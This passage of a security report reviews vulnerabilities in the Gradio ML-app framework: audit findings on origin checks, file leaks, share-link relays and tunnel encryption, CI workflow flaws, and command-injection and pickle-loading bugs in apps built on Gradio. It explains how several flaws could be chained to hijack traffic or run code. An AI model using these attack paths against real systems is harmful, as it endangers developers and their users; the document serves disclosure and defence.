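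The standard fix is to give each request its own copy of the settings, so that one visitor's request cannot change another's page. Gradio fixed the flaw in version 5.0. GitHub's advisory lists no workaround for older versions, unlike its advisories for findings 1, 2 and 3.

### Outputs that leak files

Finding 16 was the post-processing weakness described earlier, in which a component that expected a file could treat a user's text as a file path and return the file at that path.

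GitHub's *GHSA-4q3c-cj7g-jcwf* (2024) lists 12 affected components, which make up much of Gradio's standard set. Seven of them, including those for audio, video and downloads, turned plain text into a file. Chatbots and text boxes that accept attachments did the same with files inside more complicated messages. Two other components accepted a file's details as structured data, and the code display component read files directly.

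An application could be vulnerable without any obvious mistake by its developer. For example, a wholesaler's application might have a drop-down list of three price lists and a download button. A function passes the name the user selects to the button, and the developer assumes the name can only be one of the three.

Finding 15 was that the drop-down list accepted any value, even if the developer had explicitly ruled out custom values. An attacker could therefore send the name of the wholesaler's customer database instead of a listed option, and the download button would deliver that file.

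The auditors rated finding 15 low-severity, but GitLab's *GHSA-26jh-r8g2-6fpr* (2024) warns that it becomes more serious when combined with a flaw that lets an attacker download files. A team that fixed only high-severity findings would have left the drop-down list unfixed, and the next component that used its value without checking it could have created a new leak.

Fixing only the drop-down list would not have been enough either, because an application with a text box in its place would still have leaked files. Gradio repaired both flaws in version 5.0. Developers on older versions could check the value against the permitted choices inside their own function, as Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-26jh-r8g2-6fpr gradio* (2024) recommends.

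Current versions still carry some risk because Gradio lets a function return most files in the folder from which the developer started the program. An attacker can download the wholesaler's customer database if it is in that folder and the function accepts free text. Gradio can't block all such files, because many functions legitimately return the location of a file they have just created there.

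### High, moderate or critical

The auditors rated all six of these findings high. The public advisories are less uniform. Applying the CVSS formula to the ratings in each advisory gives these scores:

| Finding | CVSS version 3 score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no origin check with a cookie | 8.8 | 4.44.0 |
| 2: "null" accepted as local | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 3: fetching any address | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 10: uploaded scripts | 5.4 | 5.0 |
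| 13: race over the address | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 16: leaked files | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The scores for findings 1 and 2 differ by more than three points, although both flaws let a hostile website steal a logged-in user's token and files. The scorer rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as high for finding 1 but low for finding 2. Finding 2 also applied to requests without a cookie, so it was not obviously less serious.

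The score for finding 13 is stranger because GitHub describes stolen passwords and files, yet the score lists low harm to confidentiality and high harm to availability. For finding 16, the scorer rated the harm to confidentiality as low. The file-reading flaws of December 2023 received a high rating for a similar loss, though an attacker could use them against many more applications. In an application that meets the conditions for finding 16, the auditors' rating seems closer to the real danger.

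Scores for the same flaw can also differ between databases. GitLab scores finding 3 at 9.8, or critical, because it rates all three kinds of harm as high, while GitHub labels the flaw moderate. If a company repairs critical flaws within days and moderate ones within months, how soon it repaired finding 3 would have depended on which database its scanner used.

### What the lower ratings cover

Finding 9 was informational, which usually means that it describes a poor practice that does no immediate harm. Gradio's developers had written their own versions of several security-critical functions for handling file paths. New versions of such functions can easily miss unusual cases, such as upward steps in the middle of a path, that developers of widely used libraries have had years to discover.

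Three other findings support the auditors' concern. Finding 4 was the way around Gradio's folder check mentioned in the previous section. Finding 7 let an upload end up one folder above the intended one. Finding 8 let users read files one folder above Gradio's custom components folder, which could reveal the components' source code, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2024101079* (2024). The auditors rated Finding 4 low and the other two low or informational. But Gradio had repaired path traversal in June and December 2023, and the auditors were still finding it in July 2024. Replacing the home-made functions would do more to prevent further cases than repairing each one.

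Finding 23, the only one rated medium, concerned applications that use OAuth, which lets people log in with an account they already have elsewhere, such as one with Hugging Face. In these applications, the endpoints for uploading and retrieving files remained exposed. They appear to lack authentication, so someone who contacts them directly can skip the login. A developer testing the application through its web page might never notice the flaw, because the login works there.

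Finding 14, rated low, was another mistake that Gradio had made before. A server that compares a submitted key with the correct one may stop at the first wrong character. A guess that begins correctly then takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who measures many responses can work out the key piece by piece. A safe comparison takes the same time however much of the guess is correct. Gradio fixed this flaw for application passwords in February 2024, but five months later the auditors found the same kind of comparison protecting a page of usage statistics for the application.

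Findings 1, 2, 3 and 14 all concerned a check or a type of flaw that Gradio's developers had worked on earlier in 2024 or that someone had just reported to them. Someone who reports a flaw has usually found one example and has no duty to look for others. The auditors had the whole codebase and time to look for the same mistake elsewhere, which is a good reason to pay for an audit even when a project already responds quickly to reports.

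### Why secure defaults were difficult

Most web developers build one application and know who will use it. Gradio's developers don't know whether an application will have a login, run only on a laptop or appear inside someone else's website. Trail of Bits gave this as the reason why no single set of strict defaults suited every application. Many of the strict rules that would have prevented the six findings also would have blocked something that people use Gradio for:

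| Strict default | Use that it would block | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests from other websites | Showing an application inside a blog post or course page | 1, 2 |
| Refuse web addresses as inputs | Submitting a video by its link | 3 |
| Accept only a few file types | Models that work with unusual formats | 10 |
| Require a fixed server address | Share links, whose addresses the developer does not choose | 13 |
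| Never treat returned text as a file's location | Functions that create a file and return its location | 16 |

Trail of Bits thought it unrealistic to let each developer choose the rules, and Hugging Face agreed that developers should not have to set up such measures.

Gradio's developers instead tried to have the server detect the conditions it was running under. The origin check of February 2024, for example, applied only when the application ran on the local machine, where other websites rarely have a legitimate reason to connect. Gradio still accepted requests from other sites to applications running elsewhere. Before merging the change, abidlabs tested it on a Space and confirmed that people could still embed the application in a page in two ways and use it from a Python program.

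A reviewer, akx, asked whether an existing setting in the web server's code could do the same job. abidlabs replied that the setting could restrict the permitted websites, but couldn't apply that restriction to local applications alone. The developers therefore wrote their own check, in which the auditors found the flaws they reported as findings 1 and 2. The standard setting would have avoided some of that risk, but would have broken embedded applications.

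This approach also leaves some private applications unprotected, because the server cannot tell them from public demonstrations. A hospital that runs a Gradio application with a login on its own server, for example, probably does not want other websites to read its responses. A stricter default for every application with a login would protect the hospital, but it would break those embedded in other sites, and their developers would have to find the setting to re-enable embedding. Hugging Face told Trail of Bits that ease of use was "core to Gradio's appeal", and the two companies looked for fixes that preserved it.

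### Repairs and prevention

The auditors reviewed the repairs before the release and concluded that they sufficiently addressed all 27 issues. Hugging Face included the fixes in version 5.0 and told developers that they would not have to change their code much to benefit from them. It also published the full audit report.

The report and the advisories came out on 10 October 2024, the day after the release, and gave both defenders and attackers details of the flaws. Version 4 had a fix for finding 1, but developers had to move to version 5 to fix the other five high-severity server flaws. Those who delayed were running software with publicly documented flaws, as were people running the old version 3 applications described in the previous section.

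Gradio issued advisories for 13 of the 27 findings that day. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2024101078* (2024) summarises nine of them, and its companion bulletin covers the other four. Most of the remaining findings either concerned Gradio's own servers and release process, where users had nothing to install, or were rated informational. However, Finding 23 affected users' applications and had the second-highest rating, but was not among the 13, so a scanner that relied on those advisories would have missed it.

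Trail of Bits also spent considerable time advising Gradio's developers on how to avoid similar mistakes. The developers adopted several of its suggestions, including security tests that run automatically when the code changes. One such test could send a request with a cookie and a foreign origin and confirm that the server refuses it. If a later change reintroduced finding 1, the test would fail before the release.

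Fuzz tests cover cases that nobody has thought of. They work well for a function that decides whether a file is inside a folder, because a program can generate thousands of odd paths and find mistakes by comparing the function's answer for each path with the file's actual location.

The developers also run Semgrep and CodeQL on new code. These tools help catch repeated mistakes, such as the unsafe comparison in finding 14. Once someone has described the pattern, Semgrep can search for it throughout the code. The scans would probably miss a race like finding 13, which appears only when two people's requests overlap, and so would a fuzz test that makes one function call at a time.

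## The audit of Gradio 5: share links and the release pipeline

A share link sends a Gradio server's traffic through machines that the Gradio team runs, so users' data can leak even if the server itself has no flaws. Trail of Bits examined these machines as the second main part of its audit. The auditors checked whether Gradio had configured them securely, whether an attacker could guess a share link, and whether Gradio encrypted the traffic. They found problems with the configuration (finding 19) and the encryption (finding 11), and rated both high severity. None of the 27 findings concerns guessable links.

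### How a share link works

A developer's laptop is usually behind a router that blocks incoming connections from the internet but allows outgoing ones. Gradio gets around this with an open-source program called frp (Fast Reverse Proxy). The frp client runs on the developer's machine and connects to the frp server, which runs on a relay that Gradio keeps online. The client holds this connection open as a tunnel, so the relay can pass visitors' requests through it to the laptop.

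Suppose Nadia, a forestry student, has a model on her laptop that recognises tree diseases in photographs. She turns on sharing so that her supervisor, Henrik, can try it:

1. Gradio downloads the frp client if the laptop does not already have it.
2. Gradio asks another of its team's machines, the API server, where to connect.
3. The API server replies with the relay's address and a port number, which identifies the right program on that machine.
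4. The frp client connects to the relay and opens the tunnel.
5. The relay gives the application a public address with a random part, and Nadia sends this link to Henrik.
6. Henrik opens the link and uploads a photograph. The relay passes it through the tunnel to the laptop, where the model runs, and returns the result to him.

The link expires after 72 hours, according to Gradio. An organisation that wants longer-lasting links, or does not want its data to pass through Gradio's machines, can run its own relay.

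Before Gradio adopted frp, it sent a private key for SSH, a system for encrypted connections between machines, to anyone who connected to the Gradio machine. According to *CVE-2023-25823* (2023), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, recipients could use the key to reach other people's shared applications. Gradio patched this flaw in version 3.13.1 but recommended version 3.19.1 or later, which used frp. The API server's codebase still contained code and settings from the old design when the auditors examined it in July 2024.

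### Control of the API server

The API server ran nginx, which receives requests from the internet and passes each one to the right program on the same machine. It also ran Docker, which runs other programs in isolated environments and has a control interface that lets an administrator start and stop them. On the API server this interface required no login, which was more dangerous because other machines could reach it.

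Finding 19 was a mistake in nginx's configuration that let outsiders reach any program on the machine, including Docker's control interface. Docker can start a program with access to the machine's entire disk, so anyone who controls Docker can take over the machine. The auditors proved this by gaining root access, or unrestricted control.

An attacker with the same access could have changed the API server's reply in step 3. For Nadia and Henrik, the result would have been as follows:

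| Step | Normal operation | API server under an attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The reply contains the address of Gradio's relay | The reply contains the address of the attacker's machine |
| 4 | Nadia's laptop opens a tunnel to Gradio's relay | Nadia's laptop opens a tunnel to the attacker's machine |
| 6 | Henrik's photograph passes through Gradio's relay | Henrik's photograph passes through the attacker's machine, which records it |

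The attack would have worked even if Nadia's application had no flaws. A password on the application would not have helped, because Henrik would have sent it through the attacker's machine with everything else. Trail of Bits warned that an attacker could redirect all tunnels this way and record uploaded files and chatbot conversations. As with finding 13, the attacker could probably have hidden the theft by forwarding the traffic.

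Tunnels that were already open would have stayed connected to the real relay until they reached the 72-hour limit. Once they had all expired, every application using Gradio's sharing service would have been sending its traffic to the attacker. An application with its own relay would probably have been safe, since it does not need Gradio's API server to find one.

The Gradio team repaired this flaw on its own server, which protected users of every Gradio version at once. Users had no control over that server, so before the repair they could protect themselves only by avoiding share links or running their own relay.

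### Secrets, permissions and old code

Trail of Bits lists three lesser findings about the same infrastructure. One (finding 20, rated low) is that the Gradio team had stored secrets in the API server's code repository, where anyone with read access could see them. The owner has to cancel such a secret and issue a new one, because deleting it from the current files leaves it in the repository's earlier versions.

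Finding 21 was a secret for Slack, a workplace messaging service, in Hugging Face's public copy of the frp code. Some Slack secrets only let a program post messages to one channel, while others also let it read conversations. The auditors rated the severity "undetermined", perhaps because they could not tell what this secret allowed or whether it still worked.

Finding 22, also low severity, concerned nginx, whose configuration had already exposed Docker. Its configuration files had insecure permissions. Permissions control which accounts on a machine can read or change a file. If they are too loose, an intruder who has taken over a minor program may be able to change settings that only an administrator should control.

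After the audit, the Gradio team removed all the code left over from the old share-link design. Trail of Bits did not attribute finding 19 to that code, but expected the smaller codebase to reduce the risk of another compromise. Any unused setting can expose a program by mistake, and the mistake is likely to go unnoticed because nobody uses the setting.

The team also began to set up its servers with scripts instead of by hand, so that colleagues can review the settings before they take effect. With a manual setup, an administrator can change a setting without anyone else seeing it.

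### The unprotected half of the journey

Nadia is working on a hotel's Wi-Fi network when Henrik opens her link. His browser shows an encrypted connection, but that encryption covers only the connection between his browser and the relay. The photograph then travels through the tunnel to Nadia's laptop, and before version 5.0 Gradio did not protect the tunnel properly (finding 11). Someone who controlled the hotel's network could have read the photograph and altered the model's answer on its way back.

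The attacker had to be on the route between the relay and the laptop, so this flaw was harder to exploit on a large scale than finding 19. But developers often work on networks they do not control, and neither Nadia nor Henrik would have seen a warning.

Trail of Bits described the problem as a lack of "robust" encryption, which suggests that the tunnel had some weak protection. *CVE-2024-47871 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies it as missing encryption. GitHub scored the flaw 8.2 under version 4 of CVSS, which calculates scores differently from version 3, and rated the harm to confidentiality as high and the harm to integrity as none. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with the entry's description, according to which attackers could modify data in both directions.

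In version 5.0, Gradio (2024) added TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, to the tunnel. The frp client also checks the relay's certificate, which identifies the server, against one it trusts. Without this check, the attacker at the hotel could pose as the relay and decrypt everything the laptop sends through the tunnel.

This fix might not stop an attacker who took over the API server again. If the API server supplies the trusted certificate along with the relay's address, the attacker can replace both.

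Fixing finding 11, unlike finding 19, required users to act, because the client on their machines also had to change. NVD advises users to upgrade to version 5, or to host production applications on a server with encrypted connections instead of using share links.

### An unchecked download and an unchecked address

Gradio downloads the frp client as a ready-made program and runs it on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Before version 5.0, Gradio did not check that the downloaded file was the right one (finding 17), so an attacker who gained control of the download site could have made Gradio run a malicious program instead.

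NVD's *CVE-2024-47867 Detail* scores this flaw at only 2.1. The scorer assumed the attacker already had extensive access, which is reasonable because an attacker would first have to break into the download site. But the scorer also rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, which seems too lenient. A malicious client could read Nadia's files, her access keys and the model itself. It could also reach many people, because everyone creating their first share link on a machine would download it.

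Gradio now contains a checksum for each of 15 versions of the client, which cover different operating systems and processors. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Gradio calculates the checksum of the downloaded file and compares it with the stored one. At first, a mismatch produced only a warning. The developers then made it an error that stops the process, which is much safer because people tend to ignore warnings when a program still works.

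Finding 18 concerned the relay address that the API server sends in step 3. Gradio included it in the command that starts the frp client without checking that it was a valid address. Command-line programs also take options this way, so if the client receives unexpected text instead of an address, it may treat that text as an option.

The auditors rated this finding low, presumably because an attacker would need to control the API server's reply, but Finding 19 gave an attacker that control. Together, the two flaws might have let an attacker interfere with the program on Nadia's laptop as well as read her traffic. In a copy of the later code that a user posted on Hugging Face, Gradio passes the address as a single value with its own label, so the client is less likely to misinterpret it.

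The Gradio team finished the share-link repairs before the October release. In *Gradio 5*, Hugging Face's notes on the beta version, the team reported that it had fixed all 27 issues except one related to server-side request forgery, and that Trail of Bits had confirmed this.

### Strangers' code in the release pipeline

Gradio's source code is in a public GitHub repository. Automated programs called workflows test changes to the code, update the project's website and prepare releases. Some workflows need secrets, such as a key that allows changes to the website.

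Anyone can propose a change to the code by opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the change into their version. Testing the change before a maintainer reviews it can save time, but it means running a stranger's code. This is safe only if the machine that runs the tests holds no secrets and cannot modify the repository.

People had been reporting mistakes in Gradio's workflows since at least November 2023. The first, CVE-2023-6572, could have let an attacker compromise the repository. It has a critical rating on *gradio-app / gradio*, the list of Gradio reports on the bug-bounty platform huntr, and a reward of $1,500, the highest on the list.

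CVE-2024-1540, published in March 2024, was a command injection flaw in a workflow that tested how Gradio's pages looked. The workflow copied details of the pull request into a script before running it. A contributor chooses some of these details, such as the branch name, and could have hidden a command in them. OSV's *CVE-2024-1540* (2024) recommends that the script instead read the details from environment variables while it runs. The machine then treats them as plain text.

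About ten weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2024-4253* (2024) described the same mistake in another workflow. This one only printed the names of the contributor's repository and branch in a log, but it did so by inserting them unsafely into a command, which an attacker could have used to steal three tokens.

Huntr lists six reports about Gradio's workflows up to June 2024. It paid a reward for two and marked the other four "informative", including CVE-2024-4253 and a report on several workflows at once. A bounty hunter who had found one such flaw therefore had little financial reason to look for more in the other workflows.

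### Eight workflows at once

On 7 July 2024, in the same month as the audit, Alvaro Muñoz of GitHub's security research team reported eight vulnerable workflows to the Gradio team. GitHub Security Lab (2024) numbered them GHSL-2024-150 to 157. These workflows had a different flaw from the earlier ones, and an attacker could exploit it without disguising a command as a branch name.

An attacker would have opened a pull request or, in one case, commented on one. Either action started a workflow, which started others that had access to secrets. These privileged workflows identified the version of the code that included the attacker's changes, downloaded it and ran it as part of their normal operation. Gradio's developers had separated the first workflow from the privileged ones, but this gave no protection because the privileged workflows still ran the attacker's code.

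Seven of the eight let an attacker mark changes as having passed or failed their tests, which could mislead a maintainer into accepting a harmful one. The eighth, "generate-changeset", gave much broader access. The workflows exposed the following in addition:

| Workflow | Additional access |
|---|---|
| test-hygiene, test-functional | None listed |
| tests-js | Two identifiers for the service that hosts the website |
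| test-python | A Hugging Face token |
| deploy+test-visual | A token for a visual testing service |
| deploy-spaces | Four keys and tokens for publishing applications |
| deploy-website | Keys for an Amazon cloud account, and tokens for the website host and the visual testing service |
| generate-changeset | Permission to change everything in the repository, and a token for posting comments |

GitHub Security Lab was not certain that an attacker could run code in the generate-changeset workflow, but reported it because the workflow loaded a stranger's files while running with extensive permissions.

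The Gradio team acknowledged the report on 30 July, 23 days after the researchers sent it, and asked how feasible it was to read secrets from the memory of the machine running a workflow. A secret may be in that memory even if the workflow never passes it to the attacker's code. The researchers replied with a demonstration the same day. They asked for an update on 5 September and published their report on 25 September, 80 days after first sending it.

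It is not clear when the team repaired all eight workflows. Gradio 5.0 included a change called "Ci security tweaks", but the team did not link it to GitHub's report. Hugging Face mentioned the report when it announced the audit results, and said the attack required someone to have "cleverly dumped" a machine's memory. The auditors reviewed the fixes for their own findings but not for GitHub's.

### What the auditors found in the workflows

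The auditors' three findings on the pipeline were less serious than GitHub's. Finding 25, rated low, was that several workflows identified other developers' ready-made steps by a name, such as a version label. The owner of a step, or anyone who breaks into the owner's account, can move the label to different code. The workflow would run the new code the next time it started, and Gradio's developers would see no change in their own files. Hugging Face warned that an attacker could use this to tamper with releases or steal secrets.

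The usual fix is to identify each step by its commit hash, a long code that refers to one exact version. Corrections to the step are then no longer automatic, and the maintainers have to update the hash themselves to get them.

The other two findings were informational. Finding 26 was an incorrect condition in a workflow. Conditions decide whether a step runs, so a mistake in one can cause the workflow to skip a safety check or run a step for the wrong people. Finding 27 was a possible command injection in a workflow for deleting old Spaces. It was the same type of flaw as CVE-2024-1540, which had been public for more than three months.

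### How a stolen credential could reach every user

Developers usually install Gradio from PyPI, a public collection of Python packages, which accepts a new version from anyone who has the project's publishing credential. An attacker who stole this credential could add a few lines to the genuine code that copy secrets from the machine, then publish it as the next version. Developers who install Gradio without specifying a version would receive it automatically. The added lines would run with the permissions of each developer's application, so they could also read its users' data and the model's files.

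In August 2026, people and automated systems downloaded Gradio more than 550,000 times a day. A malicious version could reach many machines before anyone removed it, although it would not affect every download, since many applications require a fixed version of Gradio. Checking the public source code would not reveal the change, because the attacker would have altered only the published package.

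None of the secrets that GitHub Security Lab listed was a PyPI credential, so the most direct route to a malicious release was through generate-changeset. With permission to change everything in the repository, an attacker could have altered Gradio's code and waited for the maintainers to publish it, or tried to alter the workflow that prepares releases. The maintainers might have noticed either change. The attacker could have used the other stolen keys against the website and Gradio's own Spaces, but not directly against the library.

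### Known abuse and the design since 2024

There is no public evidence that an attacker used any of these flaws. Neither company reported an earlier intrusion into the API server, but neither described searching for one. A database run by the security company Corgea lists 80 advisories for the Gradio package and no cases of malware. This is weak evidence, because the database can include only malware that someone has found and reported.

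Share links still go through an frp relay that Gradio runs. The tunnel is now properly encrypted, but only as far as the relay, which has to read each request to route it. Whoever controls the relay can still read Henrik's photographs.

Older versions also lack the fixes to the developer's side of the tunnel. Version 4.19.0, the most downloaded in the quarter before August 2026, came out before Gradio added TLS and the error for a mismatched client. If the relay still accepts connections from these versions, anyone on the network path to the laptop can exploit finding 11.

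## Flaws in applications built with Gradio

Trail of Bits audited Gradio's own code but not the functions that developers write and run inside it. Sylwia Budzynska, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, searched for flaws in those functions while Gradio 4 was current. She found 11 vulnerabilities in public projects, including stable-diffusion-webui, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

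### Following input from source to sink

Budzynska used data-flow analysis, which follows a value through a program from a source to a sink. A source is a place where untrusted input enters, such as a web form. A sink is an operation that can do harm if an attacker controls its input, such as running a system command or opening a file. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, looks for paths from a source to a sink that have no sanitizer, which is code that makes the value safe.

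Suppose an archive has an application that makes thumbnails of scanned maps. The user types the name of a folder into a text box and presses a button. CodeQL follows the name through the code:

| Step in the code | How CodeQL classifies it |
|---|---|
| Gradio passes the typed text to the developer's function | Source |
| The function joins the text to the rest of a command that makes thumbnails | The whole command is now untrusted, because part of it is |
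| The function gives the command to the operating system | Sink |

The application doesn't check the name before using it, so CodeQL raises an alert. The developer could fix the flaw by accepting only names on a list of the archive's folders.

CodeQL already had descriptions of many sinks, and of the sources in older web frameworks such as Django and Flask. It had none for Gradio, so Budzynska wrote them. Because Gradio uses text boxes to display results as well as to take input, she had to count a text box as a source only if the developer had listed it as an input to a function. Once she had added her descriptions to CodeQL's library, its existing searches for command, file and database flaws worked on Gradio applications. She could then run a search on up to 1,000 GitHub projects at once.

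GitHub does not report how many applications she searched or how many alerts were false, so the 11 flaws are a poor basis for estimating what share of Gradio applications are vulnerable.

### Components that accepted any value

Budzynska first checked which components a developer could trust. Besides the slider, drop-down list and checkbox tests described earlier, she sent a list of two values to a set of radio buttons, which should allow only one, and "Poland" to a group of checkboxes that offered only the USA, Japan and Pakistan. Gradio 4 passed everything on to the developer's function, so she treated every input component as a source.

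Visitors can bypass the page and send values that aren't in a list, so the server has to check each value against its own copy of the list. Gradio 5 has done this since the audit's finding 15. Budzynska mentions no similar change for sliders or single checkboxes. She considered revising her CodeQL descriptions but left them unchanged because many applications still ran older versions, so some of CodeQL's alerts about applications on Gradio 5 may describe attacks that no longer work.

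### What the searches found

Seven of the 11 flaws were in two projects: one in stable-diffusion-webui and six in kohya_ss, an interface for training Stable Diffusion models. In December 2024 Budzynska reported 13 more flaws in Applio, a voice conversion tool. GitHub Security Lab's advisories and the related vulnerability records give the following picture:

| Project | Class of flaw | Number | Repair |
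|---|---|---|---|
| stable-diffusion-webui | File writing through path traversal | 1 | Fix written in April 2024 |
| kohya_ss | Command injection | 4 | Version 23.1.5 |
| kohya_ss | Changing files in any folder | 2 | Version 23.1.5 |
| Applio | Server-side request forgery, three of them with file writing | 4 | None recorded in the advisory |
| Applio | Writing, reading or deleting any file | 5 | None recorded in the advisory |
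| Applio | Unsafe loading of model files | 4 | Fix written in February 2025 |

The stable-diffusion-webui flaw was in a page for backing up settings. The application names each backup file with the date and time, followed by a name the user enters and a file extension. It did not check the user's name for `..`, which moves up one folder in a path, so an attacker could write the file outside the backup folder. This worked only on Windows, probably because the added date turns the first part of the path into a folder that does not exist. Linux returns an error when it reaches the missing folder, while Windows removes both that folder and the `..` from the path before looking it up. The attacker could create only JSON settings files, and OSV's *CVE-2024-31462* gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.3.

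GitHub Security Lab emailed the maintainer in February and March 2024, then publicly asked for a contact on 8 April, 60 days after the first email. A fix was ready the same day.

The kohya_ss code protected some user inputs but not others. A page for captioning images converted three numerical settings to whole numbers before adding them to a system command, which was effective because a whole number cannot contain a second command. But the page added the name of the image folder as the user had typed it. The quotation marks around the name did not help, because an attacker could type another one to end the quoted text. A page for grouping images added even the group size to the command without converting it.

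According to GitHub Security Lab, an attacker could exploit the command injections on Linux and similar systems but not on Windows, where the application started programs without a shell to interpret commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-32027* rates one of the four injections as critical, with a score of 9.1. Its description gives 23.1.5 as the fixed version, but its list of affected versions runs to just before 24.0.1. A scanner that relies on the list would flag installations that are safe according to the description.

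The other two kohya_ss flaws were in tools for editing captions. One tool added text to caption files in any folder the user named, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-32024* scores this flaw at 6.5. An attacker could choose the file's contents and extension, but the folder had to contain an image, and the new file would take the image's name. The other tool found and replaced text. An attacker who knew the contents of a service's configuration file could use this tool to alter the file. Those contents are often easy to find out because many services come with standard configuration files.

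Several of the Applio flaws were more dangerous in combination. One let an attacker make the server download a page from its internal network, but the attacker could not see the response. Another made the model export function return any file whose path the user sent, even though the interface offered a drop-down list. An attacker could therefore use the first flaw to save an internal page on the server and the second to retrieve it.

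GitHub Security Lab (2025) first heard back from Applio's maintainer 48 days after sending its report. The maintainer fixed the four loading flaws within days, and the lab prepared to publish the details once its 90-day deadline ended in March. On 19 March, Tenable's *CVE-2025-27778* (2025) noted that the fix for one of these flaws was in Applio's main code but not yet in a numbered release. People who installed only numbered releases still had the flaw after its details were public.

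### Files that run code when loaded

Python's pickle format saves a program's objects to a file so they can be rebuilt later. The file can contain instructions to call functions, so a program that loads a stranger's pickle file may run the stranger's code. This makes loading a sink, and a common one in machine learning, because PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves models with pickle.

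Version 1.6 of browser-use/web-ui, an interface for an AI agent that operates a web browser, unsafely used pickle to load saved settings from files that users uploaded. A format that holds only text and numbers would have been enough.

GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 5* describes how a CodeQL user wrote a search for similar flaws and got no results. CodeQL had recognised both the source and the sink, but it lost track of the value between them. Budzynska found two gaps:

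- Gradio gives the function an object that represents the upload, with the file's location stored inside it. CodeQL did not assume that the location was untrusted just because the object was.
- When the function opened the file, CodeQL stopped again. It normally assumes that an attacker controls a file's location and not its contents. With an upload it is the other way round, because Gradio chooses the location and the user supplies the contents.

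Budzynska added a rule for each gap, and CodeQL then found the flaw. She did not recommend the rules for every search, since they would cause false alarms in searches for path traversal. A scan without them could miss the flaw, so a developer whose application loads uploaded files can't take a clean result as evidence that it is safe.

In Applio, the four loading flaws let a user choose the location from which PyTorch's loader would load a model. An attacker could use Applio's download and upload flaws to put a malicious file on the server, then load it to take control of the application, including its models and its users' recordings.

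GPT-SoVITS, another voice tool, had the same weakness. Tenable's *CVE-2025-49840* describes a value from a drop-down list that reached PyTorch's loader, and no fix was available at publication. OSV's *CVE-2025-49840* (2025) dates the record to July 2025 and gives it a CVSS v4 score of 8.9. NVD's *CVE-2025-49837* (2025) covers a similar flaw in another part of the tool.

On 30 November 2026, another GPT-SoVITS flaw became public, in an endpoint that sets which model the server uses. An attacker needs no account, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026) gives the flaw a critical score of 9.2. That day, OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it. A check on a drop-down list would probably not help, because an attacker can contact the endpoint directly. OffSeq describes the affected software as GPT-SoVITS "through version 0", while the 2025 records use version names based on dates, so a scanner that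 compares version numbers could easily miss vulnerable installations.

An application can avoid most of this risk by letting users choose only among models that its owner has checked. PyTorch also has a "weights only" setting, which limits the loader to the model's numbers and a few simple types. The developer then has to separately supply the code that defines the model, and that code also needs to come from a trustworthy source.

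### Loaders that promise safety

Some libraries are meant to load a complete model from an untrusted file without running code embedded in it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested two of these libraries in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, all of which let an attacker run code. The study assumed that the attacker had to persuade a user to load a malicious file on the user's own machine. If a web application loads users' files, the attacker can submit the file to the server without having to persuade anyone.

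The first library was Keras, which has a "safe mode". A Keras file describes the model's layers in JSON, and the loader builds the Python objects that the description names. The researchers wrote a description that named a Python function for running system commands as if it were a layer, and Keras ran it. Keras 3.9 restricted the names to trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then bypassed the restriction using functions inside Keras, including one that turned safe mode off.

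The third Keras flaw was simpler to exploit. For models in an older file format, Keras accepted the safe mode setting but ignored it without warning. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and said that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary. It had earlier told the researchers that "models are code". Keras's developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

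The second library was Skops, which asks users to approve any unfamiliar types in a file before loading it. Two flaws let an attacker show the user something harmless, because Skops checked one part of the file's description but acted on another. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both. The third flaw was in the feature that generates model documentation, which switched to a pickle-based loader without a warning if the file was not in the Skops format. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to allow this explicitly.

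With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers also uploaded their test files to its model repository, where four scanners check files for known dangers. Two of the malicious Skops files received the label "Safe", because none of the scanners supported the format. Some harmless Keras models received the label "Unsafe".

The researchers then surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Each person rated how comfortable they would be running the same Keras code with safe mode off and on:

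| | Safe mode off | Safe mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Average comfort, out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| People worried that the file could run code | 44 | 8 |

Four of the eight who still worried were security specialists, so only four of the 44 other participants saw a risk. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the same people answered both questions, and a change this large is unlikely to be chance. Some of the extra comfort was justified, since safe mode does block one known route to running code, but participants were wrong to stop worrying altogether.

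### Who should prevent these flaws

Budzynska wrote that all frameworks have sources and sinks and that "there's nothing inherently wrong about it". In her view, vulnerabilities arise when developers use a framework's features insecurely. The folder name flaw in kohya_ss strongly supports this. A text box has to accept any text, and the function that ran the command belongs to Python, so Gradio's developers could not have made that code safe with a different default.

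The argument is weaker for drop-down lists. A developer who offers three choices has already given Gradio's server the list of acceptable values. If Gradio does not enforce that list, every developer has to know the check is missing and write their own. A check inside Gradio protects all of their applications without affecting honest users, who never send a value outside the list. It also relies less on the maintainers of small projects, who can leave a security report unanswered for weeks.

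One way to divide the responsibility is to ask whether an attack would still work if every component accepted only the values it offers:

| Input | Use in the application | Would the attack still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Folder name in a text box (kohya_ss) | Part of a system command | Yes |
| Uploaded settings file (browser-use/web-ui) | Loaded with pickle | Yes |
| Link to a model (Applio) | Address that the server contacts | Yes |
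| Model from a drop-down list (GPT-SoVITS) | Location of a file to load | No, if the list is fixed and its files are safe |

Only the application's developer can fix the first three flaws. The last is partly Gradio's problem, and Budzynska accepts that such flaws may not be exploitable in Gradio 5. The developer of GPT-SoVITS should still check the value, because the application may run on an older version of Gradio or receive the same value through another endpoint.

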